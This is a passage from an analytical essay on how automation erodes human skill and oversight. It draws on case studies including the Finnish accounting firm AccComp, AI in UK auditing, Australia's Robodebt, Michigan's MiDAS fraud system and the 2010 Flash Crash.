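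This puts newcomers at greater risk, and an institution may find that risk harder to notice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that the loss of an existing skill is relatively easy to notice, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass, and that restoring the practice is in principle a simple remedy. But Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that nobody has yet established a solution. A tax office could at least compare an experienced examiner's unaided work with their record from before it used the model. It would have no such record for a recruit who joined afterwards, and might not discover what they had never learned until it needed them to work without the model.

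## Whether organisations can take automated work back

An accounting firm in Finland switched off a piece of software and only then discovered that its staff could no longer do the work themselves.

### The firm that switched its software off

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returned to it with more interviews. The firm, which the papers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps the books of other companies. Part of that job is fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. A Finnish company may write off one amount in its own accounts and another for tax, and its accountants must track the difference for years. Mistakes build up and become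 hard to trace. The law and the tax office give little practical guidance, so people learn mainly by doing the work.

In 2008 AccComp bought software that did most of this automatically. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a method of depreciation. The program calculated the rest, produced a report that looked just like the tax form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. In 2015, after seven years (more than ten, according to the earlier paper), managers replaced it with a general accounting system to make the firm's IT more uniform. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and found that they no longer knew how to do the work.

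The researchers came across this by accident in November 2016, when they were interviewing 13 employees about automation in general and three experienced accountants said they were struggling with fixed assets. By September 2020 the researchers had done 25 interviews with 16 people, including two from the software company and one from the national association of accounting firms. In the follow-up interviews they avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee used it first, and they asked interviewees about inconsistencies in their earlier answers.

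### How the skill disappeared

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with a set of feedback loops. People can reduce the burden of a task by practising until they are good at it, which is slow, or by giving it to software, which works immediately. Once the software has removed the burden, they have little reason to practise.

The loss of skill then reinforces itself. Reliable software makes people complacent, so they pay less attention and their skill declines. The task becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software. At AccComp, the accountants stopped following how the program reached its figures and stopped keeping up with tax law. One recalled not paying attention during training because the software would already include the new rules. Finally, they stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. One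 accountant pasted the program's suggested answers into her replies to the tax office.

A second loop involved management. The software saved time and reduced errors, so managers saw no need to insist on training. They had appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. Managers encouraged the other accountants to attend courses too but didn't require it, and nobody tested what they knew. The key user was unhappy about the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

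Nobody noticed, because everyone judged the work by its results, which were excellent. The tax office had often queried the firm's reports before 2008, but rarely did so once the software was producing them. "There was no danger", one accountant said, because the software worked. The software also had a function that explained its calculations. The accountants hardly used it, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think it reassured them, since they could look something up if they needed to.

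The accountants had also lost track of what the work involved. When the firm was planning the new system, they couldn't say which functions it would need. The planners left out the function that allocated the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because they thought it was a luxury. Nobody did this by hand, because nobody realised that it had to be done. By the time the tax office and clients asked why balance sheets didn't match, some allocations had been missing for up to two years.

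### How it recovered

AccComp first had to pay consultants from the old software company to trace the missing amounts and correct the reports. An accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again.

The accountants then taught themselves the work. They could still open old client records in the discontinued program, so they compared its figures with their own calculations to work out how the program had produced them. They read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. Managers held workshops on example cases, sent staff to courses run by the chamber of commerce, and this time made attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals for their successors. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

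The recovery took a lot of staff time. One accountant who had handled fixed assets as a side task now spent most of her time on them. The accounting manager complained that the manual work used up almost all of a thin profit margin, though he also valued staff regaining the knowledge to question a wrong number. The firm later added some automation to the new system but still expected its teams to understand the work.

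This was easier than it might have been because the software company was still in business, the old program still opened, the rules were public, and the head of the unit knew fixed-asset accounting well. Outsiders also noticed the errors. They are less likely to notice when a tax office overlooks dishonest returns.

### How much one firm can tell us

AccComp is good evidence that an organisation can lose a skill without noticing, but not of how often this happens. The researchers learned of the problem because the change had gone badly, and firms that take work back smoothly attract less attention. They relied on people's memories and had no test scores from before or after. Only four interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. Professional accountants who reviewed the feedback model found it relevant to their work, which makes it more plausible but doesn't measure the strength of each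 loop.

The case also involves both loss of skill and failure to acquire it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that one of the accountants had never done fixed-asset work before the software arrived. Some of the disruption also came from poor planning. If the firm had listed everything the old program did, it would have known about the missing allocations, even if its staff had needed help to make them. The researchers suggest comparing firms that kept the same software with firms that later dropped it. This would help separate the effects of automation from those of a badly managed replacement.

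Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls the general problem "capability debris", meaning that removing an AI system doesn't restore the human ability it displaced. He cites the AccComp case in support, so his argument isn't independent evidence. He also shows how little anyone knows about other cases. Amazon abandoned a tool it had developed for scoring job applicants after finding that it was biased against women. Journalists reported the bias in detail, but no independent account covers whether using the tool had changed recruiters' own judgement.

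### Auditors who rely on machines

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of people who can't do it themselves. Auditing is therefore already a form of oversight, and some people want to extend it to AI developers. If automation weakens auditors' judgement, it also makes that oversight less reliable.

Accounting researchers have worried about decision aids weakening professionals' expertise since 1998, when Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance. According to Seethamraju and Hecimovic's summary in *AI Use in Auditing*, the theory holds that professionals rely on a decision aid more if the task is complex, the aid is familiar and it approaches problems as they do, and less if they are experts at the task. Arnold and Sutton predicted that people who relied on such aids for years would lose expertise, and that the profession's knowledge would grow more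 slowly because fewer people would work problems out for themselves.

Later studies support parts of the theory. In one experiment, novices found more weaknesses in a company's controls without a decision aid than with one. In a large audit firm, junior auditors who used a restrictive system felt they were better auditors because the system made their tasks easier, an effect researchers call an illusion of competence. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also cite studies of other business software that found no loss of skill, or found that people had lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the system. Knowing the system may be enough for a firm until the system changes.

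A 2023 extension of the theory gives more weight to how the aid is designed, including how much it restricts its users and how well they can see what it does. Related research found that novices lose less when a system shows them explanations automatically. AccComp's software may have failed to protect its users because accountants had to choose to read its explanations.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people about AI in auditing, including seven partners at audit firms. They found no loss of competence so far. The firms mostly used AI for narrow tasks, generally let auditors choose whether to use it, and had people review the results. One firm had given its AI platform to more than 10,000 people in 14 countries. Several interviewees worried about early-career auditors. One partner said that auditors need experience of the routine work AI could take over, but would lose practice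 at difficult judgements if AI made those instead.

The partners' answers are reassuring about how their firms intended to use AI, but they are weak evidence about skill. Partners have a reason to speak well of their own firms, and the researchers didn't test anyone's skills. AccComp's accountants would have given equally reassuring answers in 2014.

### Checking every transaction

The best argument for automating audits is that people can examine only a small part of a large company's records. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100,000 accounting entries are fraudulent. An auditor who examines 100 entries at random has about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the ten:

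$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{100{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.01$$

Now suppose software scans every entry and flags eight of the ten frauds, along with 1% of the honest entries, for a total of about 1,008 flags. If the auditor examines 100 of these at random, the chance of seeing at least one fraud rises to about 57%. Real auditors look for large or odd entries rather than choosing entirely at random, so the software would improve a good auditor's chances by less, though the improvement could still be far larger than any plausible loss of skill.

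The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, reported in 2020 that data analysis was widespread in audits of accounting entries and suggested that it might also deter fraud. Some audit firms now use machine learning to search all of a client's entries or sales for unusual patterns.

But a flag from the software doesn't establish that anything is wrong with an entry. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) points out that a procedure covering every item may be less conclusive about each one than traditional testing. In the example above, 1,000 of the 1,008 flags are false alarms, and the auditor has to recognise the other eight. The software makes the auditor's judgement much more productive but doesn't replace it. An auditor who had lost the ability to tell a strange but honest entry from a fraud could examine all eight and dismiss them.

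### Do audit firms know whether their tools help?

The UK's six largest audit firms could not say how much their automated tools had improved their audits when the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asked them in 2024. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of them formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. Firms that monitored use did so mainly to find out how many teams used a tool, typically to manage licences. The firms did test whether tools worked before introducing them. They said they were looking to develop better monitoring, which the FRC encouraged.

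Testing a tool before release can show that it finds unusual entries. To find out whether audits have improved, a firm would also need to know what auditors did with the results and what they missed. Without that information, it can't tell whether the tool helps auditors catch more errors or makes them careless. The FRC (2025) said that AI has "significant potential to enhance audit quality". That is a reasonable expectation, but the firms had not yet shown that AI had improved their own audits.

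Only some of the six firms had written policies for retiring a tool. The FRC expected firms to retire few tools at first but more as they adopted newer technology, and it encouraged them to prepare. AccComp's experience suggests that such a policy should cover what staff can still do without the tool, as well as what happens to the software.

The FRC's 2026 guidance covers AI that generates text or carries out a series of steps on its own. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. According to *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (Barbour, 2026), the FRC did not issue it in response to failings it had found in audits. The FRC acknowledges in the guidance that human expertise may erode over time, but it classes this as a risk to the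 organisation and does not address it, focusing instead on the quality of individual audits.

Yet the safeguards it recommends depend on that expertise. The FRC wants reviewers who can spot errors in the AI's work. It suggests they may need to form their own view first, for example by listing the main risks in a company's accounts and comparing their list with the AI's. A reviewer who has only edited the AI's lists may find this hard. The guidance also recommends monitoring how a tool performs and how it affects audit quality, which would begin to fill the gap that the 2025 review found.

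In November 2026 the FRC issued guidance on auditors' independence when they use AI (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). It warned firms not to exaggerate what their AI can do to sell clients extra services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*). Firms that use AI to attract clients have a commercial reason to believe that it improves their audits, which makes it more important to measure its effect independently.

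### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

An audit firm can keep its senior staff in practice and still run short of successors if it stops hiring juniors. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of it in records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13%, relative to less exposed occupations, since generative AI came into wide use in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

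*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found a similar pattern in résumés from about 285,000 US firms. Firms that adopted generative AI came to employ fewer juniors than other firms, mostly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

Critics reply that AI wasn't the only change in 2022. Interest rates rose sharply, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline after excluding technology firms and adjusting for changes that affected all of a firm's staff. This rules out the simplest versions of the objection, but some other pressure could still have fallen hardest on junior office jobs.

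Evidence from Denmark is more reassuring. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of AI chatbot use to official records for 11 occupations, including accountants, and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. This is better evidence about existing workers than about how many beginners employers hire. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among the US workers most exposed to AI. They found tentative signs that young people were entering exposed occupations less often, but the result was only just statistically significant.

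A modest fall in junior hiring therefore looks likely in some US occupations, though how much AI contributed to it is uncertain. The effect on oversight will depend on what work the remaining recruits do. A firm that hires half as many juniors but has them work through cases themselves may end up with more competent reviewers than one that hires the usual number and has them approve an AI's output.

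### What the records of Fogbank left out

An institution with few experienced people and few successors has to depend on its records. The US nuclear weapons programme found its records inadequate when it tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 warhead. Production had ended by about 1990, but the government needed more to refurbish the warheads. GAO reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The resulting problems delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and cost $69 million.

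Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the process from the surviving records, but the material came out wrong. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explains why. Modern suppliers cleaned one of the ingredients more thoroughly than their predecessors had. This removed a chemical that used to react during processing and leave an impurity that Fogbank needed to form properly. The original workers never knew the impurity mattered, and their specifications set only a maximum for the chemical, so an ingredient with almost none of it passed every test. Once engineers understood the problem, they added the chemical back.

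Automation did not cause this loss, and a secret material is an extreme case. But better record-keeping alone would not have prevented it, because the original workers could not have written down something they didn't know. AccComp's accountants could reconstruct their work from tax law and the old program's figures, which showed what a correct answer looked like, but the wrong ingredient met the Fogbank engineers' specification. If production had never stopped, the cleaner ingredient would still have spoiled a batch, but people who had made good batches would have been there to investigate.

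## Whether automated public agencies can still find and correct their errors

The Finnish accounting firm learned of its mistakes from clients and the tax office. Public agencies have appeals, courts and ombudsmen to uncover mistakes, but these usually start from one person's complaint about one decision. When a computer makes the decisions, the mistake may be in a rule it applies to hundreds of thousands of people.

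### From the caseworker to the system designer

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, trace how automation changed the Dutch office that awarded student grants. Before automation, officials decided each application themselves. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They could also be unfair. The department head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

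The office installed its first computers in the 1960s, to store information and print decisions. Automating one step required standardising the steps before it, so officials' freedom gradually shrank. By the early 1980s they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

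Discretion moved from the office's caseworkers to the lawyers and programmers who turned the law into software. They had to choose what a vague term meant or which databases to link, and an administrative court later rejected a choice they had made about travel expenses. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects everyone's cases rather than just one caseworker's.

The office also loses the people who used to see a whole case. Bovens and Zouridis give the example of Dutch speeding fines. Drivers who showed that a road sign had been missing could once ask the prosecutor for a lower fine. A prosecutor who heard about the same missing sign from five drivers might also have had it replaced. Under the system introduced in 1990, cameras record the offence, a computer issues a fixed fine, and the law no longer allows a reduction for a missing sign.

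### How Robodebt turned honest reports into debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. By law, most of these benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The system spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person couldn't explain the difference, the system generated a debt.

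Suppose someone earns 26,000 Australian dollars from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. If the tax record shows the job as lasting all year, averaging the earnings over that year gives $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The person then appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights they spent on benefits.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), describes a similar case. The complainant, Ms H, stopped working for a business in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefits. The tax data showed her working there all year, and in 2016 she received a demand for $5,874.53. Another complainant, Mr S, was a security guard whose shifts varied. He confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, without realising that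 the system would then average it, and he received a debt of $3,777.43. Both challenged the decisions, and the department then reduced their debts to zero.

The department was already comparing its records with the tax office's long before Robodebt. Each year it found about 300,000 discrepancies, and its staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. For 2016–17 it planned 783,000 interventions, about 39 times the number of discrepancies its staff had been investigating each year. Much of the saving came from the department no longer using its legal powers to get pay records from employers. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left six years earlier with firms that no longer existed.

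The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved a class action's first settlement. Some of these people did owe money, because a debt could be unlawful even when the amount wasn't too high. Glenn found that averaging sometimes worked in the recipient's favour. But the department had never estimated how many debts were too high.

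### Why it took more than four years to stop

Many people noticed the problem, including some before the scheme began.

| When | Who raised the problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy | The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Her warnings went unheeded |
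| Late 2016 | Recipients and the media | The department paused the scheme and improved its letters and website |
| By May 2017 | A tribunal, in about 29 decisions | The government neither changed the rule nor appealed to a court |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The first check failed because officials withheld information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official at Human Services intentionally misled Social Services by telling its staff the scheme would not involve averaging. The Cabinet proposal, one of 51 from the social services portfolio that year, stated that no new legislation was needed, and the ministers on the budget committee worked mainly from short summaries. The commission also blamed an unrealistic timetable, pressure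 from above, and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. It concluded that competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law.

Staff who handled cases could see the rule's effects but had no power to change it. Taylor wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She later told the public inquiry into robodebt about the flaws she had seen. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017, after warning that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people.

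The tribunal had more power, but each decision could cancel only one person's debt while the system went on producing others. Murphy wrote that the government could have prevented much of the distress by following these decisions, or by appealing so that a court could settle the question.

The Ombudsman's investigation was the best chance to correct the rule, but it led to better letters and a clearer website instead. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. He noted that about 20% of people who received a letter turned out to have no debt, about the same as under the manual process. But this figure counted only people who replied with a satisfactory explanation. Someone who never received the letter, or couldn't find old payslips, still counted as a debtor. The comparison therefore couldn't show how many of the people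 who didn't reply owed nothing.

Glenn also had incomplete information. The anti-corruption commission found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during Glenn's investigation. The commission cleared four of the six people it investigated, and found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence by either of the other two. The scheme resumed after Glenn's report and ran for another two and a half years.

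### The software and the officials

Robodebt's software did what officials had asked for. Glenn found that the system could calculate a debt correctly from correct fortnightly figures. Officials chose to average income when they lacked those figures, and to make recipients prove the result wrong. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff applied the same method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies.

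Automation made those choices much more harmful. Under the manual system, everyone who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to their explanation and help them enter the right figures. The online system removed that conversation for many people at the same time as the department moved from the most suspicious cases to ones where a debt was less likely. With staff for only 20,000 investigations a year, the department could not have made the same mistake on this scale manually.

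The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry at which Taylor gave evidence, made 57 recommendations. Several would help the department trace a single complaint to a faulty rule. The commission recommended that managers review and respond to feedback from frontline staff, that lawyers bring important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and that outside experts be able to inspect the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

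Compensation is taking much longer than ending the scheme did. The 2021 settlement was worth $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million. The last payments are expected in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended (Beach 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

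### Michigan's accusations of fraud

Michigan made a similar mistake before Robodebt began. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared people's benefit claims with their employers' records. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the plaintiffs' account of how it worked. MiDAS spread a worker's pay evenly over a three-month quarter, even if they had earned it all in a few weeks. It then sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

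A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose the job, and receive $300 a week in benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would spread the pay evenly over all 13 weeks, so the worker would seem to have hidden $500 of income in each week on benefits. The agency could demand the $2,400 back and add a penalty of up to four times that amount, for a total of up to $12,000 before interest. People flagged by Robodebt were usually accused only of owing money, while those flagged by MiDAS were also accused of lying to get it.

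Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings. Robert Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

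Claimants and their lawyers forced the agency to confront the problem. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund, and by then the deadline to appeal could have passed. Appeal judges could overturn findings but, like the Australian tribunal, only one case at a time. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings later that year, almost two years after it had started. In 2022 the state agreed to settle a separate case for $20 million. Michigan never held an inquiry like the Royal Commission, so much less is known about what its staff noticed or whom they told.

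Here too, officials made the decisive choices. They treated a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire as proof that someone had intended to deceive the state, when they could have used the same software to list cases for staff to investigate.

### Does a human reviewer help?

Some laws now require a person to review the computer's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they defer to algorithms or override them in the wrong cases. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt systems they should have rejected, and a front-line worker to blame when those systems fail.

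Ms H's experience shows how a review can fail. She asked for a reassessment and sent bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer repeated the system's mistake, deciding that she had worked for the business all year. She then received a letter confirming that her review was complete and that she need do nothing more. Eight days later, a debt collector asked her for the full amount. The 44% error rate in Michigan also supports Green's argument, because an agency could have described all of those cases as having human involvement.

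But reviewers at the Australian department corrected many debts when they had better evidence. One woman asked for a reassessment online and received a text message at two in the morning upholding the original decision. A specialist later worked from her payslips and reduced her debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21. These examples come from complaints, so they don't show how often reviews succeeded, but they suggest that a reviewer needs information the computer didn't have. In Michigan, the error rate was about half as high where staff had taken part. Staff may have caught some of the errors, or they may have handled different kinds of cases.

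Green's critics can therefore reply that flaws in oversight are a reason to improve it. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer offer one way to do so. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions so that others check them. This is fairly close to Green's position. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they begin.

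Green is right that a reviewer can't fix a bad rule. Even a perfect reviewer of individual Robodebt cases would have reduced thousands of debts while the department kept sending out more. Someone with the authority to change the rule also had to add up the corrections and ask why there were so many. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the compliance officers knew enough to see the risk but lacked the power to reduce it.

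### What automated records make possible

Decisions made by thousands of clerks have errors too, and these can be much harder to find. The Dutch official who refused a grant because of a car might not have written down the reason. A computer applies the same rule to everyone and can record which data it used, so an auditor can rerun old cases, compare similar people and look for patterns. Bovens and Zouridis suggest publishing the decision trees so that citizens and interest groups can challenge them.

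Robodebt shows the value of such records, although the government used them very late. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the people whose debts had depended on it. It had refunded $707.9 million by the time of the first settlement, and it agreed to sort about 648,000 people into categories according to how it had calculated their debts, with an accounting firm checking the results. Murphy called the programme this required "huge" and costly, but the work might have been impossible if thousands of officials had each used their own rough method of estimating income.

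Automation can also improve decisions. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the software covered only part of a decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. An agency that automates part of each decision and keeps its staff as a safeguard could therefore do worse than one that automates completely, if the rule written into the software is correct.

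The US Treasury reported in October 2024 that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion lost to cheque fraud in the previous financial year. That is good evidence that automation can find wrongdoing by others, though it doesn't show how many honest payments the system flagged. Insight, a program at the US Social Security Administration, is a closer example of an agency checking itself. It looks for about 30 kinds of possible error in draft decisions on disability benefits. The judge still decides the case and can ignore a warning that makes no sense.

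Detecting an error is only useful if someone acts on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for dealing with the model's warnings.

### AI that drafts rules and helps decide cases

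The designers whom Bovens and Zouridis describe turned laws into software. Some agencies now use AI to write the rules as well. In January 2026 ProPublica reported in *Government by AI?* that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing, and the department's top lawyer said the rules needed only to be "good enough".

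AI has also helped decide which rules to abolish. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had been used at the housing department to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks. Ten lawyers working full time for those two weeks would have had about 45 minutes per section, which is enough to read most of them but often too little to find out why they were written.

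Agencies have generally kept a person involved in the individual decisions most likely to cause harm. In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary. A clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. But Medicare pays the companies a share of the money they save, so they profit from refusals and have little financial reason to look for wrong ones. If Green is right, the clinician's involvement could make these refusals look more careful than they are.

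A draft regulation gets more scrutiny than a benefit decision. Agency staff have to check it, the White House reviews the most important ones, and the public can usually comment before a rule takes effect. Courts can strike it down afterwards. These checks work best when someone at the agency can explain why the rule says what it does, which is harder if a model chose the wording and staff only approved it. But they still let people who might object see the rule. Robodebt's averaging rule never went through this scrutiny, because officials assured Cabinet that the law didn't need to change.

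## What regulators learned from failures of automated trading

Robodebt's averaging rule ran for more than four years before the Australian government abandoned it. People usually notice a faulty trading program within minutes, because prices jump and the firm running it loses money. Financial regulators have had several such failures to study since 2010. If early failures make institutions better overseers, the improvement should be easiest to see in financial markets.

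### How trading programs set one another off

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy or sell. Someone who wants to sell immediately gets the highest price any buyer is offering, then the next highest once those buyers' orders are filled. The price therefore drops quickly when few offers to buy are left.

Many of the offers come from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds to profit from tiny price differences. These firms avoid holding much for long. When a price moves sharply, a program may sell what it holds and withdraw its offers. This is sensible for the firm, since the data could be wrong or another trader could know something the firm doesn't. But if many programs withdraw together, the next sale pushes the price down further, which makes more programs withdraw.

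Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes modern markets, like nuclear power plants, as "interactively complex and tightly coupled". Their parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee, and a fault can spread before a person understands the first price move. People therefore have to oversee markets mostly beforehand, by setting limits, and afterwards, by working out what happened.

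### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and then recovered almost completely. No news explained the fall. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in a joint report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 share index.

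| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | In an already nervous market, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders and others buy the first ones. |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders begin selling on what they have bought. The price falls about 3% in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13 | In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up holding only about 200 more. |
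| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's computers stop E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini price steadies and begins to recover. |
| 2:47:54 | Many individual shares are still falling. Accenture, a consulting company whose shares had cost about $40, trades at one cent. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price, and most shares have recovered. |

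The fund company's program aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though there are no new buyers. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, whereas a person might have noticed that the price was collapsing and stopped.

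The individual shares fell partly because exchanges had not coordinated their safeguards. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture and two other large companies. Orders for those shares then went to other exchanges, which may have had even fewer buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

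### Months of reconstruction and years of argument

The regulators' staffs published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and their full report nearly five months after it, on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The SEC had no single record of orders across all the exchanges, so its staff had to assemble one from many sources. An advisory committee made its recommendations in February 2011.

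The report blamed the large sale in a market already short of buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini account to examine how intermediaries had behaved. The high-frequency traders reacted to price changes much as they had on the three previous days. Together with slower firms doing similar work, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund company wanted to sell 75,000. They had never been willing to hold enough contracts to absorb such a sale, so the market could fail even if they worked as usual.

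Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) points to a different weakness. Traders normally keep prices on different markets aligned by buying an asset where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive. The paper's evidence suggests that this trading broke down, leaving the fund company to sell to the few buyers in one market. This is compatible with the joint report's explanation, because the same sale would have done more damage without trading between markets.

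In April 2015 US authorities named another cause of the crash. The CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. It alleged that his program placed four to six very large sell orders, kept them a few steps from the current price so that nobody would accept them, and cancelled nearly all of them. He had run the program, with close to $200 million of orders, for more than two hours just before the crash.

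Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea didn't settle whether he had helped cause the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and found little or no relationship between large orders far from the current price and later price movements. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They couldn't rule him out completely, because researchers had the orders but not the programs that sent them, and some of those programs might have been checking for the kind of signal he created.

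The large sale is the better-supported explanation, but experts with unusually complete data were still arguing over the cause six years after a failure that lasted minutes. Such disputes can delay reform after a failure.

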